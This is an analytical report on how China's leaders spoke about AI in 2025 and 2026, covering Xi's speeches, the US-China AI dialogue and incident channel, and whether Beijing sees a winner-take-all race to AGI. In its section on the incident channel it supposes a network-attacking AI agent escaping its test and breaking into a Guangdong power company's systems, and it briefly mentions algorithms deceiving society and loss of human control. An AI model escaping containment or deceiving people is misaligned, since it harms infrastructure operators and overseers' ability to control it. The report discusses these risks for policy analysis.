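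Wen fears that people will gradually hand over their judgement, following predictions because they are usually right and describing their own lives in terms of parameters and returns on investment. Wen sees a deeper danger when AI decides who receives information, resources and opportunities, and ordinary people can neither understand nor challenge the decisions. People then become data points, and society becomes a testing ground for algorithms. Wen blames a Western habit of valuing only efficiency and answers it with Marx, for whom machines extend human powers, and Confucius, who said that a gentleman is not a vessel. The proposed remedies are laws, ethics reviews at every stage, public education, and clear duties for platforms and developers. Wen doesn't discuss governments that use algorithms to make decisions about citizens.

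Arcesati infers that the Party may be moving towards a broad definition of human control that covers people's judgement and power as well as the behaviour of machines. Many Western discussions of AI safety focus on the danger that a superintelligence could end human life, while Wen describes a danger that could come from systems already on sale. The two dangers overlap, because a society that has stopped questioning its algorithms would struggle to notice if one started to deceive it.

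The essay is part of a longer campaign. In June, Yang Jianlei had published almost the same sentence about AI's nature in *Qiushi*'s sister journal, also on 求是网. Both say that AI is still stored-up labour and an extension of human intelligence, however ingenious the algorithms and however vast the computing clusters. Yang adds that AI has no independent consciousness or values, and that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgement. If AI is only ever a tool, 失控 (loss of control) can mean an accident or misuse, but hardly a machine with aims of its own.

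Not every Party journal holds to this. In August, 群众, which the Party publishes in Jiangsu province, asked scholars to answer Xi's four questions. Tang Shiqi, who heads Peking University's School of International Studies, answered the one about thinking machines. He wrote that AI already reasons more rigorously than the strongest human brain, and asked whether people can avoid surrendering their place as masters of the world. He thinks intuition and morality still set humans apart but leaves open whether they always will. This is one professor's view in a provincial journal, but the editors printed it as an answer to a question from Xi, so the subject was evidently not forbidden.

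### How specialists interpreted the address

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She argues that leaders used to mention safety in passing or at the end of a speech, whereas Xi gave it a prominent place. She also cites his remarks of 8 July. When Chinese models lagged, she says, officials regarded the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and regulated applications instead. Now that the models are near the frontier, she argues, China has to engage with other countries' concerns if it wants to lead.

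The evidence for a shift is mixed. Safety was second of four points in Shanghai but last of six in Beijing, and the April 2025 readout already had a full paragraph on it. The change is mostly in vocabulary. Lu's explanation for the timing is plausible, and she acknowledges that the motive may be opportunistic. If the interest in safety came with success, it would suggest that Chinese leaders think a leading power can be cautious, or needs to appear so.

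Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects tighter rules, most likely more pre-release testing of what models can do and stricter limits on what companies may release. Similar forecasts after April 2025 were only partly right, but hers is more specific. A compulsory test focused more on whether a model can help someone build a weapon or attack a network than on the content it produces would be much stronger evidence of concern about advanced AI than the speech.

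She was also struck that Xi stood by open source. Rising training costs tempt companies to keep their best models private and charge for them, and the more capable an open model is, the more harm a stranger can do with it. But she also sees a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology while the United States offers no cheap, open alternative. She regards WAICO as part of the same bet, that developing countries will prefer a Shanghai institution to ones they had no part in building. China has had little success founding such bodies before, and she wants to see a broader membership before she is convinced.

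Schaefer's two expectations are in tension. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a chatbot, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Xi put openness and control in neighbouring points without discussing this tension. Arcesati mentions press reports that China may restrict foreign access to some of its open models, but can't tell whether the reason would be safety or a wish to keep know-how at home.

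### The two speeches compared

Xi used much of the same material in both speeches, and the changes are informative.

| Subject | To the scientists, 8 July | In Shanghai, 17 July |
|---|---|---|
| Features of AI | "data-driven" and three others | much the same list, with "joint creation and sharing" (共创分享) in place of "data-driven" |
| Source of progress | self-reliance | openness and open source |
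| People | recruit talented young researchers from abroad | train 5,000 people from developing countries |
| International rules | increase China's say (话语权) in writing them | a framework based on broad consensus |
| Danger | a "double-edged sword" | "loss of control" |

In Beijing, Xi discusses rivalry in terms of national strength. He says that science and innovation are increasingly a country's "core competitiveness", and he wants China to use a "window" in the global movement of talent. He doesn't say what opened it, but he is probably thinking of scientists who find the United States less welcoming than before. In Shanghai he says that AI should be a symphony and not one country's solo. The two messages are compatible, since a country can cooperate on AI and still want to lead, but Xi gave each audience the one that suited it.

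Xi's complaint about other countries came in his speech to foreigners. In January he had told officials about "external suppression and containment", but he said nothing like that to the scientists on 8 July, perhaps because foreign academicians were in the hall. He described pressure that day without saying who was causing it. Xi did not use the stock phrase "the initiative" (主动权) in either speech, but state media did, both in the commentary on the horse and in an August article by Global Times, which said that China's progress in chips had kept the initiative in AI firmly in its own hands. Yang had been franker in June, writing that China's dependence on others for advanced training chips had not fundamentally changed.

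In August, the People's Daily article *China advances global AI governance in a comprehensive manner* (2026), also written for foreign readers, described AI as a public good rather than a tool for "monopoly and competition".

Xi was more explicit about safety in Shanghai than in Beijing. This may be because the Shanghai speech was at a conference on governance, where people expected to hear about risk, while the Beijing meeting was for awarding prizes. He may also have meant the warning to reassure foreigners, but that can't be the only reason, because he had put technology slipping out of control first among the risks when he spoke to the Politburo in January.

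The translation adds to the difference. In Shanghai Xi said that China gives equal weight to development and safety (发展和安全并重). In the official English, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which omits the equal weight on development.

On 8 July Xi spoke to many of the people who would have to work out how to keep advanced AI under control. He asked them for ethical standards, monitoring and emergency plans, but not for research on how to control it.

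## The US–China AI dialogue and the Shenzhen APEC summit, autumn 2026

Two months after his Shanghai address, Xi discussed AI in person with Donald Trump during a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. The day before the visit began, Trump announced that his administration would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. China's leaders had kept that term out of their main speeches and plans. The American government was now putting it into official documents and wanted others to do the same.

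The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes Trump calling "super intelligence" a "much more accurate" term, because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he hoped other countries would adopt it and repeated his firm opposition to regulating the technology, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. In American documents, then, "super intelligence" means everything that people call AI, including phone chatbots, rather than only machines that far surpass people. Chinese officials could reject the label and still discuss the most advanced systems.

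### From trade talks to a summit

Biden and Xi had agreed in California in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and diplomats and security officials held one round in Geneva in May 2024.

The 2026 dialogue came out of trade negotiations. On 24 September, Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong said the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*. "First" refers to that mechanism, so it does not count Geneva. The AI talks were part of the eighth round of trade consultations, held in the United States just before the summit. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused there on creating a channel for warnings about AI incidents, according to Berkowitz's (2026) Axios report, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Some of the groundwork may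 be older. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication on AI risks among the results of the presidents' meetings in Beijing in May and Washington in September, without saying which meeting produced it.

The trade officials who took on the AI dialogue already deal with tariffs and rare earths, so either side can tie a promise about AI to a commercial concession. This suits China, which wants looser chip controls. But trade negotiators know more about customs schedules than about how AI models fail, so they would need to bring specialists.

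At the summit, Xi said that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to manage AI for good and to keep it "always under human control", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Trump had written beforehand that SI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. This fits Xi's main speeches if Trump meant that neither country should slow down, but not if he meant that AI needs no new rules, since Xi had called for some in Shanghai that July.

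### Two accounts of one agreement

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) came out late on Friday 25 September. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints its points. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) came out in English almost seven hours later, on Saturday evening Beijing time. The AI dialogue is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list, and the arrival of two pandas in Atlanta is eighth.

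| Point | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | the leaders "agreed to use the term 'super intelligence'" | no such item |
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | the two countries "established" it | the two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | the same, related to AI |
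| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | the same, for AI incidents |

The two governments evidently negotiated the sentences about the dialogue together, since these are nearly identical except for the name, in which each government used its own word for the technology. They did something similar on Iran, where Washington reported an agreement that Iran "can never have a nuclear weapon", while Beijing reported that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop one.

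The small differences in status and date probably mean little, but the accounts in the first row disagree about what happened. The White House reported that the two leaders had agreed on a term, and China did not report this.

China's list also includes a promise by the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, which may matter for AI. The two militaries might therefore discuss an accident with a military AI system directly, while one with a company's model might go through the new channel. Neither list covers how the two channels would fit together.

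### Why Beijing kept the old name

The Foreign Ministry addressed the missing item the same day in a written answer to a reporter's question. The Chinese text is on 求是网. The spokesperson said that China attaches importance to the American position and also respects the American wording (中方重视美方的立场，也尊重美方的提法). The spokesperson added that the technology was still developing and that all parties could exchange views, discuss the matter in depth and seek consensus (寻求共识).

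The Reuters report in NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue* has Beijing saying that it "valued" Washington's use of the term, which is warmer than the Chinese. In the original, China takes the American position seriously (重视) but only "respects" (尊重) the wording, which need not imply agreement. Xinhua's *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) is closer to the original.

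The ministry was politely contradicting the White House with its phrase about consensus, since governments seek a consensus when they don't yet have one. Trump had also written that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, and Gulf News' *China responds to Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ push after Xi meeting* notes that China neither confirmed nor denied this. Xi may have been courteous about the name in conversation, which would explain both Trump's impression and China's response.

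China had ordinary reasons to keep 人工智能, its term for AI. The term is in the Cybersecurity Law, the five-year plan and the name of the organisation China had founded in Shanghai ten weeks earlier. Adopting Trump's term would also have caused confusion, since Chinese uses 超级智能 both for his label and for the researchers' idea of machines that outthink humanity. It is the Chinese title of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on that idea, *Superintelligence*. An official who used it in a document on hospital software would seem to announce that such machines had arrived, a few months after Party journals had described AI as only a tool. Officials also choose their set phrases (提法) with great care and would be reluctant to take one from an American president.

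The leaders may still think a lot about superintelligence in private. But the ordinary reasons are enough to explain the refusal, so it is very weak evidence of what they expect from AI. Accepting Trump's term would also have been weak evidence, because the term doesn't refer to any decisive capability.

### What an alert would involve

Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November the public still did not know who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

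Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that can break into computer networks, and the agent escapes the test and enters the systems of a power company in Guangdong. Chinese engineers see an attack coming from American servers. They can't tell whether the US government ordered it, and some of their superiors want to hit back. A message from Washington within the hour, admitting the mistake and explaining how to block the agent, might prevent that.

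For a warning to work, the company first has to notice the escape and quickly tell its own government. That government has to be willing to admit that an American system is loose in China, which also reveals something about what American systems can do. Beijing then has to believe the warning. China has the beginnings of a domestic counterpart in the early-warning system that Xi keeps asking for. But officials everywhere dislike reporting accidents, and someone would still have to decide when one at a Chinese laboratory was serious enough to report to the Americans.

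Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's aims on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he said the dialogue should protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". That last phrase is close to Xi's formula about human control. It is broader than the sentence on nuclear weapons that Xi and Biden agreed in 2024, because it covers AI in general, but it is also much vaguer.

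The exchange on testing could be more useful. If American officials showed Chinese officials how to check whether a model can help someone attack a network, the Chinese regulator might add that check to its compulsory test, which mostly covers what a model writes. American officials might hesitate, though, because a good test for a dangerous ability also shows developers what to aim for.

According to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), a news aggregator's summary of the speech, Bessent warned that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. He also said that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

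### Xi's two speeches in Shenzhen

China hosted the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026. On the first day, Xi gave a speech to business leaders in which he listed four ways to bring prosperity to the region (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, official English text). He discussed AI under the third, innovation. He said that large AI models and "unicorns" (start-ups worth more than a billion dollars) had emerged in large numbers among APEC's members, and he called for deeper cooperation in the digital economy and AI.

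He then describes China as a "super-sized innovation testing ground", where companies try out new technology in real conditions and improve it. His examples are robots in factories and on farms, self-driving vehicles and drone delivery. This is the thinking behind AI Plus, and he presents it to foreign investors as a reason to come to China.

The next day he chaired the leaders' meeting. Xi (2026), in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, calls the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and asks the members to encourage the "broad application of AI", build an open ecosystem for innovation and improve the flow of data across borders. He also asks for an "open, fair, just and nondiscriminatory environment" for cooperation in science and technology. Li Qiang had used almost the same words in Shanghai in 2024 as a polite complaint about chip controls, which Washington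 tightened again three days before Xi spoke.

Xi's remarks at the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen repeat only the first of the four points he made in Shanghai in July, on openness and growth. He does not mention human control, loss of control or a global framework for AI. He also does not mention the World AI Cooperation Organization, which he had promoted at the previous year's summit in Gyeongju. The organisation now existed, so he no longer needed to propose it. Trump was also in Shenzhen, and the United States had not joined the organisation.

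Xi offered $20 million for APEC's practical cooperation, along with new institutions for digital technology, cross-border data, clean energy and small businesses. None of these is specifically for AI. APEC deals mainly with trade and growth, so his silence there on AI's dangers is poor evidence that he had stopped worrying about them.

### Trump's remarks and the talks on 19 November

At the leaders' meeting, it was Trump who warned that people had to watch AI and be careful with it, according to *Lãnh đạo Mỹ* (2026), a report by Vietnam's state broadcaster VOV. He thought AI was almost entirely good, with a few negative elements. He opposed regulation because it could hold the industry back, and said the United States would not let anyone destroy the technology's potential.

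When Xi met Trump that day, he said their countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) and Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) both report the remark, crediting Xinhua. VOV's summary of the day, that Xi called for development and Trump for caution, is therefore fair to their speeches but misleading about the two men.

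Xi left the risks out of his remarks to the whole meeting but raised them with Trump, whose country's companies build the most advanced models. This is modest evidence that the concern is real, because the larger audience would have served him better if he had wanted only to look responsible. However, Xinhua published the remark within hours, so it reached the wider public too. Xi had also said the same thing in Washington in September, and he did not explain in either reported remark what might escape control or what the two countries should do about it.

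Taiwan was the more contentious subject. Xi told Trump that the American side should do the "right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks in relations. Reuters put this warning in its headline and the remark on AI in its last sentence.

### The chip rules of the same week

On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Earlier controls mainly covered chip sales to China, so a Chinese company that could not buy a chip might still train a model remotely by renting time on one in a data centre abroad.

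China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the new curbs, Global Times reports. The Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, which adds that the Treasury and the State Department helped draft the curbs. Treasury Secretary Bessent speaks for the American side in the AI dialogue and sat beside Trump at the Shenzhen talks.

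Xi's public response was mild. He said the two sides should manage disagreements they could not resolve at once, so that conflicts did not escalate. The Straits Times took this as a veiled reference to the chip rules. Xi also gave Trump a rare welcome at the airport. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told the newspaper that "Trump is Xi's best option", because officials in Beijing see divisions in the administration and think Trump is friendlier than some of the people around him. She thought China had to stop the "spiral of additional export controls".

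China could retaliate by bringing back its restrictions on rare earths, though Garcia Herrero warned against this, or by letting its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire as scheduled later that month. Either step would have endangered a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027.

Xi's mildness is poor evidence about whether he sees a decisive race. Retaliation might have brought even tighter controls, so a leader who urgently needed chips had as much reason to be warm toward Trump as one who wanted exports and a quiet year. The American side spoke more openly about competing. Berkowitz writes that Trump has said the main thing in the AI race is beating China, and in September Trump explained his reluctance to add guardrails by saying he wanted to preserve American leadership. Such remarks would not have reassured the anxious Chinese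 leaders Paul Triolo described in 2025.

The incident channel could still be useful despite the chip dispute. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 while building missiles to use against each other. But the dispute makes the exchange on testing harder, since neither side will want to explain much about its best models to a government trying to get ahead of it.

### What the dialogue had produced

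By the end of the Shenzhen summit, the dialogue had produced one round of talks in September, an agreement to set up a warning channel, and Bessent's list of subjects. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". They also promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese readout cited by The Straits Times, but announced no major breakthrough.

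Both governments had promised another exchange for November, but it is unclear whether they meant a separate meeting of officials. In September, the Korea Times interpreted the promise as referring to the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the governments kept their promise with a few sentences about human control. It is also unclear whether officials met as well before the end of November, and whether anyone could use the channel by early December. The presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

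All these texts come from diplomacy. It is unclear whether a Politburo study session, a plenum or the annual economic work conference, which normally meets in December, dealt with AI between August and early December. A text from one of those meetings would be a better guide to the leaders' priorities than anything Xi said in Shenzhen.

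## Whether the speeches show a winner-take-all view

None of the main texts that China's leaders published from July 2024 to November 2026 predicted that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. The table compares those texts with the five markers of a winner-take-all view. "No" means nothing in the text fits the marker, "weak" means a passage might fit it, and "against" means the text suggests the opposite.

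| Text | Decisive technology | Lasting prize for the first | Urgency tied to a date or rival | Safety given up for speed | Resources for one or a few developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | No | No | No | Against | No |
| Speeches abroad, 2024–2025 | No | Weak: AI as "a game of the rich" | No | Against | No |
| Politburo session on AI, April 2025 | No | Weak: "win an advantage" | No | Against | Weak: chips and basic software |
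| AI Plus opinions, August 2025 | No | No | Weak: dates for use | Against | Against: six fields |
| Xi to officials, 20 January 2026 | No | No | Weak: "external containment" | No | No |
| Politburo session on future industries, 30 January 2026 | Against: no industry to charge ahead alone | No | Weak: chokepoints "as soon as possible" | Against | Weak: state firms as "national team" |
| Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Weak: "explore" AGI | No | No | Against | Weak: computing hubs |
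| Xi to scientists, 8 July 2026 | No | No | Weak: an unnamed pressure | Against | Weak: AI first of eight fields |
| Xi in Shanghai, 17 July 2026 | No | No | No | Against | Against: open source |
| Xi in Washington and Shenzhen, autumn 2026 | No | No | No | Against | No |

These ten rows are much weaker evidence than ten independent statements would be, because drafters copy approved phrases from one text to the next. The table would also look much the same if the leadership had decided in 2024 to keep AGI out of public documents.

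The winner-take-all view also covers what a country does after it takes the lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine" and describes what it expects once AI does its own research and a small lead starts to grow. The leading country uses its lead to build weapons and defences, such as drone swarms, cyberattacks that stop a rival from retaliating, or missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. Finally, it threatens or uses force to shut down everyone else's AI programmes. The doctrine assumes that the people who build the AI keep control of it.

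Xi has heard young researchers in Shanghai discuss self-improving AI, but in public he has spoken only about control, and his warnings don't fit a winner-take-all view well. A leader who doubts that people can control a superintelligence has less reason to see building it first as a victory, though he might still fear a rival having one. The AI Plus plans are closer to what Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine", in which AI does much of the work people do now without overturning the balance of power.

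### Dominance, pursued in silence

Some American officials and writers believe that China wants AI to dominate, whatever its leaders say. Herman, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, argues that Beijing wants to replace liberal societies with a "totalitarian template" and has steadily advanced its own AI plan. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. In June, the host of Brookings' podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played a clip of Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, saying that America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

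Little of this is evidence about AGI. A government could spread its political system with censorship software and cameras, without AGI. Two governments can compete without rules even when neither thinks the winner takes everything. Burgum was describing what he wanted for America. In the same podcast, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "trailing substantially".

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an invented debate from April 2025, sets out the evidence on China's own aims more fully. A Believer, who thinks China is racing the United States to AGI, and a Skeptic debate whether China's leaders expect AI to surpass humans at essentially all mental work within years rather than decades, and whether they are investing accordingly.

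In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, the Politburo called for the development of 通用人工智能. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, and the second reading is better supported here. A couple of months later, a *People's Daily* article on the meeting explained the term as AI that can do many tasks instead of one, and said it was at an early stage. The Party's 2024 study guide also used the term for models already on the market.

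Gao Wen, the computer scientist who lectured to the Politburo in 2018, provides better evidence for the Believer. In February 2025 he wrote in *People's Daily* that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI, and he called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". The Skeptic never answers this directly. But Chinese planners also talk about the commanding heights of quantum technology and of industrial applications, and only seven months earlier Gao had described AGI as a distant possibility. His article shows that someone with access to the leaders connects advanced AI with power, but not that the leaders share his opinion or that he thinks a lead would be permanent.

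The Skeptic looks instead at what ministries did with the Politburo's phrase. The industry ministry made AGI a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it described aimed at data centres with 1,024 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Officials who believed their leaders wanted AGI urgently would probably have asked for more.

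The Believer's remaining evidence comes from company founders. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said "Our destination is AGI", and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, also named AGI as his company's ultimate goal. He argued that wages make up half of the world's output, so AGI would create the largest industry in the world. That would be a very large market, but several companies usually share a market. Robin Li of Baidu disagreed with them, saying that today's most powerful AI was far from AGI.

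ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic won the debate, mainly because of government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and saw no state project to build it. It also warned against treating China as one actor, as the question does, because founders dream of AGI while officials want practical results.

The verdict is from early 2025, and some of the facts have changed since. The national plan now mentions AGI, Xi has listed AI first among the fields for state projects, and he has warned about loss of control. The warning slightly strengthens the Believer's case because people who fear AGI must think it possible, a point made in the debate. None of the three is about what a country would win by being first.

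The speeches still can't rule out that China's leaders seek dominance in AI and hide it, because leaders hiding that goal would give bland speeches. But since this view fits any possible speech equally well, no speech supports it. To be credible, it has to predict something leaders could not easily hide, such as where AI chips go.

### Competition by degrees

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge who studies AI risk, and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing to AGI. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers see current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. On their account, the top leaders want growth through the wide use of AI. They have not made AGI a national target, and it is unclear whether they want it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued that American companies are racing each other to AGI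 and using China as the excuse.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a book chapter in which Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues think that some of these actors believe the story and that others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose.

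Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, traces how this happened. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money. One official later decided it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting companies like his would let Chinese competitors get ahead. By 2024 opponents of a California safety-testing bill were warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

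This history explains why so many Americans are sure about China's aims while citing so little from Chinese sources. It doesn't settle what those aims are, because people with an interest in a claim can still be right. The fear also started from a real document, the State Council's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI innovation by 2030. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh finds it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, which is the theory behind the race. He claims that China's leaders are not acting on that idea.

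The American case also shows that talk of a race is only loosely connected to beliefs about AGI. Trump's administration opened its 2025 AI plan by declaring a race for global dominance. Yet Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Both men wanted the United States to win, but neither thought this required a decisive AI system. The same government allowed Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, to sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it hasn't consistently raced either. Since officials in Washington can talk openly of racing while doubting claims about AGI, Xi's much milder phrases about seizing the opening can also go with such doubts.

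Chinese state media are comfortable with this ordinary kind of competition. *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025), *China Daily*'s report on the April 2025 study session, ran under a line saying that the nation "strives to gain first-mover advantage". In business schools, a first mover is a company that enters a market early. Such companies do well on average for a while, but many later lose to a rival. The Lowy Institute objects to the race metaphor on related grounds, since a race has a finish line and a loser, and it is hard to say what either would be in AI.

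Several China specialists have reached similar conclusions from different material. Matt Sheehan told Transformer that the Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, has compared AI with steam, electricity and the internet. Graham Webster of Stanford sees little sign in Chinese discussion of the American story in which one laboratory crosses a frontier and opens a new era. Chinese scientists also disagree about the route to AGI. Andrew Yao and Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, both think that true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. If they are right, factories and robots are part of the route to AGI, and the distinction between applying AI and pursuing AGI is less sharp than Loke makes it.

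The by-degrees reading has an advantage over the first because it rests on what officials have written, budgeted and ordered. But it describes a policy, and policies change. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to do so if the American account of a race takes hold. Something like this may already have happened on a small scale. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the American plan made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

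### Fear of dependence

On 9 February 2026 Xi made his first local inspection of the new plan period. According to Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), reporters for Xinhua, he began at a park in south-east Beijing where about a thousand companies make operating systems, databases, servers, supercomputers and other products meant to replace foreign ones. Visitors to the exhibition hall saw a slogan that they could not wait, stand by or slacken. Xi looked at displays on AI and robots there and said that self-reliance in science and technology was the key to making China a strong modern country.

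The visit is consistent with a leader who worries mainly that someone abroad could cut off technology China depends on. The most urgent passages in the texts also fit this worry, since nearly all of them are about chips and basic software. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* (2026) argues that American pressure has given Chinese policymakers reason to build a fully self-reliant semiconductor supply chain and to do more with less computing power. Paul Triolo adds that they are also motivated by a belief that Washington is itself seeking a decisive advantage.

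It is hard to separate fear of dependence from a wish to win, because both call for better chips. Decisions about buying foreign chips do separate them, at least in the short run. A government that expected AGI to settle everything within a year or two would let its laboratories buy every good foreign chip they could get, while one that feared dependence might stop them so that domestic chipmakers had customers. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Officials had also raised fears of hidden back doors in Nvidia's chips, so protecting domestic chipmakers such as Huawei may not have been the only reason. Either way, they were willing to make their own AI companies' work harder that autumn, which fits badly with a belief that AGI would soon settle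 everything.

The chip policy fits well enough with a long race. A leader who expected the decisive system to arrive in fifteen years would want Chinese factories able to supply it and would accept some delay now. Fear of dependence also doesn't easily explain Xi's growing confidence. Someone who only wanted safety from foreign pressure could settle for second place, but in July 2026 Xi told the scientists that China was becoming a pioneer and leader. Fear of dependence probably explains the chip policy, and ordinary ambition explains more of the rest than fear does.

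### Why silence about AGI counts for little

In its article on the April 2025 session, ChinaTalk called the readout one of the "precious few utterances" on AI that come directly from Xi. Even these utterances contain only what he or his editors want published.

China's leaders might stay silent about AGI because they think it would decide everything and want to hide this from Washington, or because they think it is a fantasy and have nothing to say about it. Their silence is therefore weak evidence for either view.

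An invented example shows how much silence should change an estimate of whether China's leaders hold the winner-take-all view. Suppose someone starts by giving a 30 per cent chance that they do. Suppose also that leaders who hold the view would keep quiet about it 60 per cent of the time, and that leaders who don't would say nothing of the kind 95 per cent of the time. Out of a hundred leaderships, 30 would hold the view and 18 of those would be silent, while 70 would not hold it and 66.5 of those would be silent. The view would therefore be held by 18 of the 84.5 silent leaderships, so silence lowers the estimate from 30 per cent to about 21 per cent.

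A clear statement of the view would have changed the estimate much more. On the same numbers, 12 of the leaderships that hold the view would make such a statement and only 3.5 of the others would, which would raise the estimate to about 77 per cent. A single sentence from Xi on the lasting power of whoever builds AGI first would therefore be stronger evidence than years of speeches without one.

Repeating the calculation for each text is valid only if the leaders decide afresh every time whether to mention the subject. One standing instruction to leave it out would explain all ten silences, which would then count as little more than one. It would therefore be a mistake to repeat the calculation ten times and put the estimate below half of one per cent.

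The percentages are made up, and another reader could reasonably choose others. How much the leaders' silence lowers the estimate depends on how discreet they are. If leaders who held a winner-take-all view would keep quiet about it 90 per cent of the time, the estimate falls only from 30 to 29 per cent. If they would keep quiet just 20 per cent of the time, it falls to about 8 per cent. Twenty per cent seems too low for a country that depends on its rival's goodwill for chips, but nobody knows the right figure.

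Leaders' instructions to their own officials are more informative, because the officials may follow them. However, a state project to build AGI would need the cooperation of only a few hundred people at a few companies, ministries and power suppliers. Leaders could instruct those people in private while Xi kept telling the provinces to be thrifty. Speeches to thousands of officials are therefore good evidence of what those officials are supposed to do, but much weaker evidence of whether such a project exists.

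### Money and chips

Budgets, construction and hiring for large projects are harder to disguise than opinions. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in AI financing over five years. Its chairman said that large models were shaping the world's political and economic order and were a pillar of national security. The heads of the model developer Zhipu and of the Shanghai AI Lab helped launch the programme. This is the Believer's best evidence in ChinaTalk's debate, and it combines strategic language with a large financial commitment.

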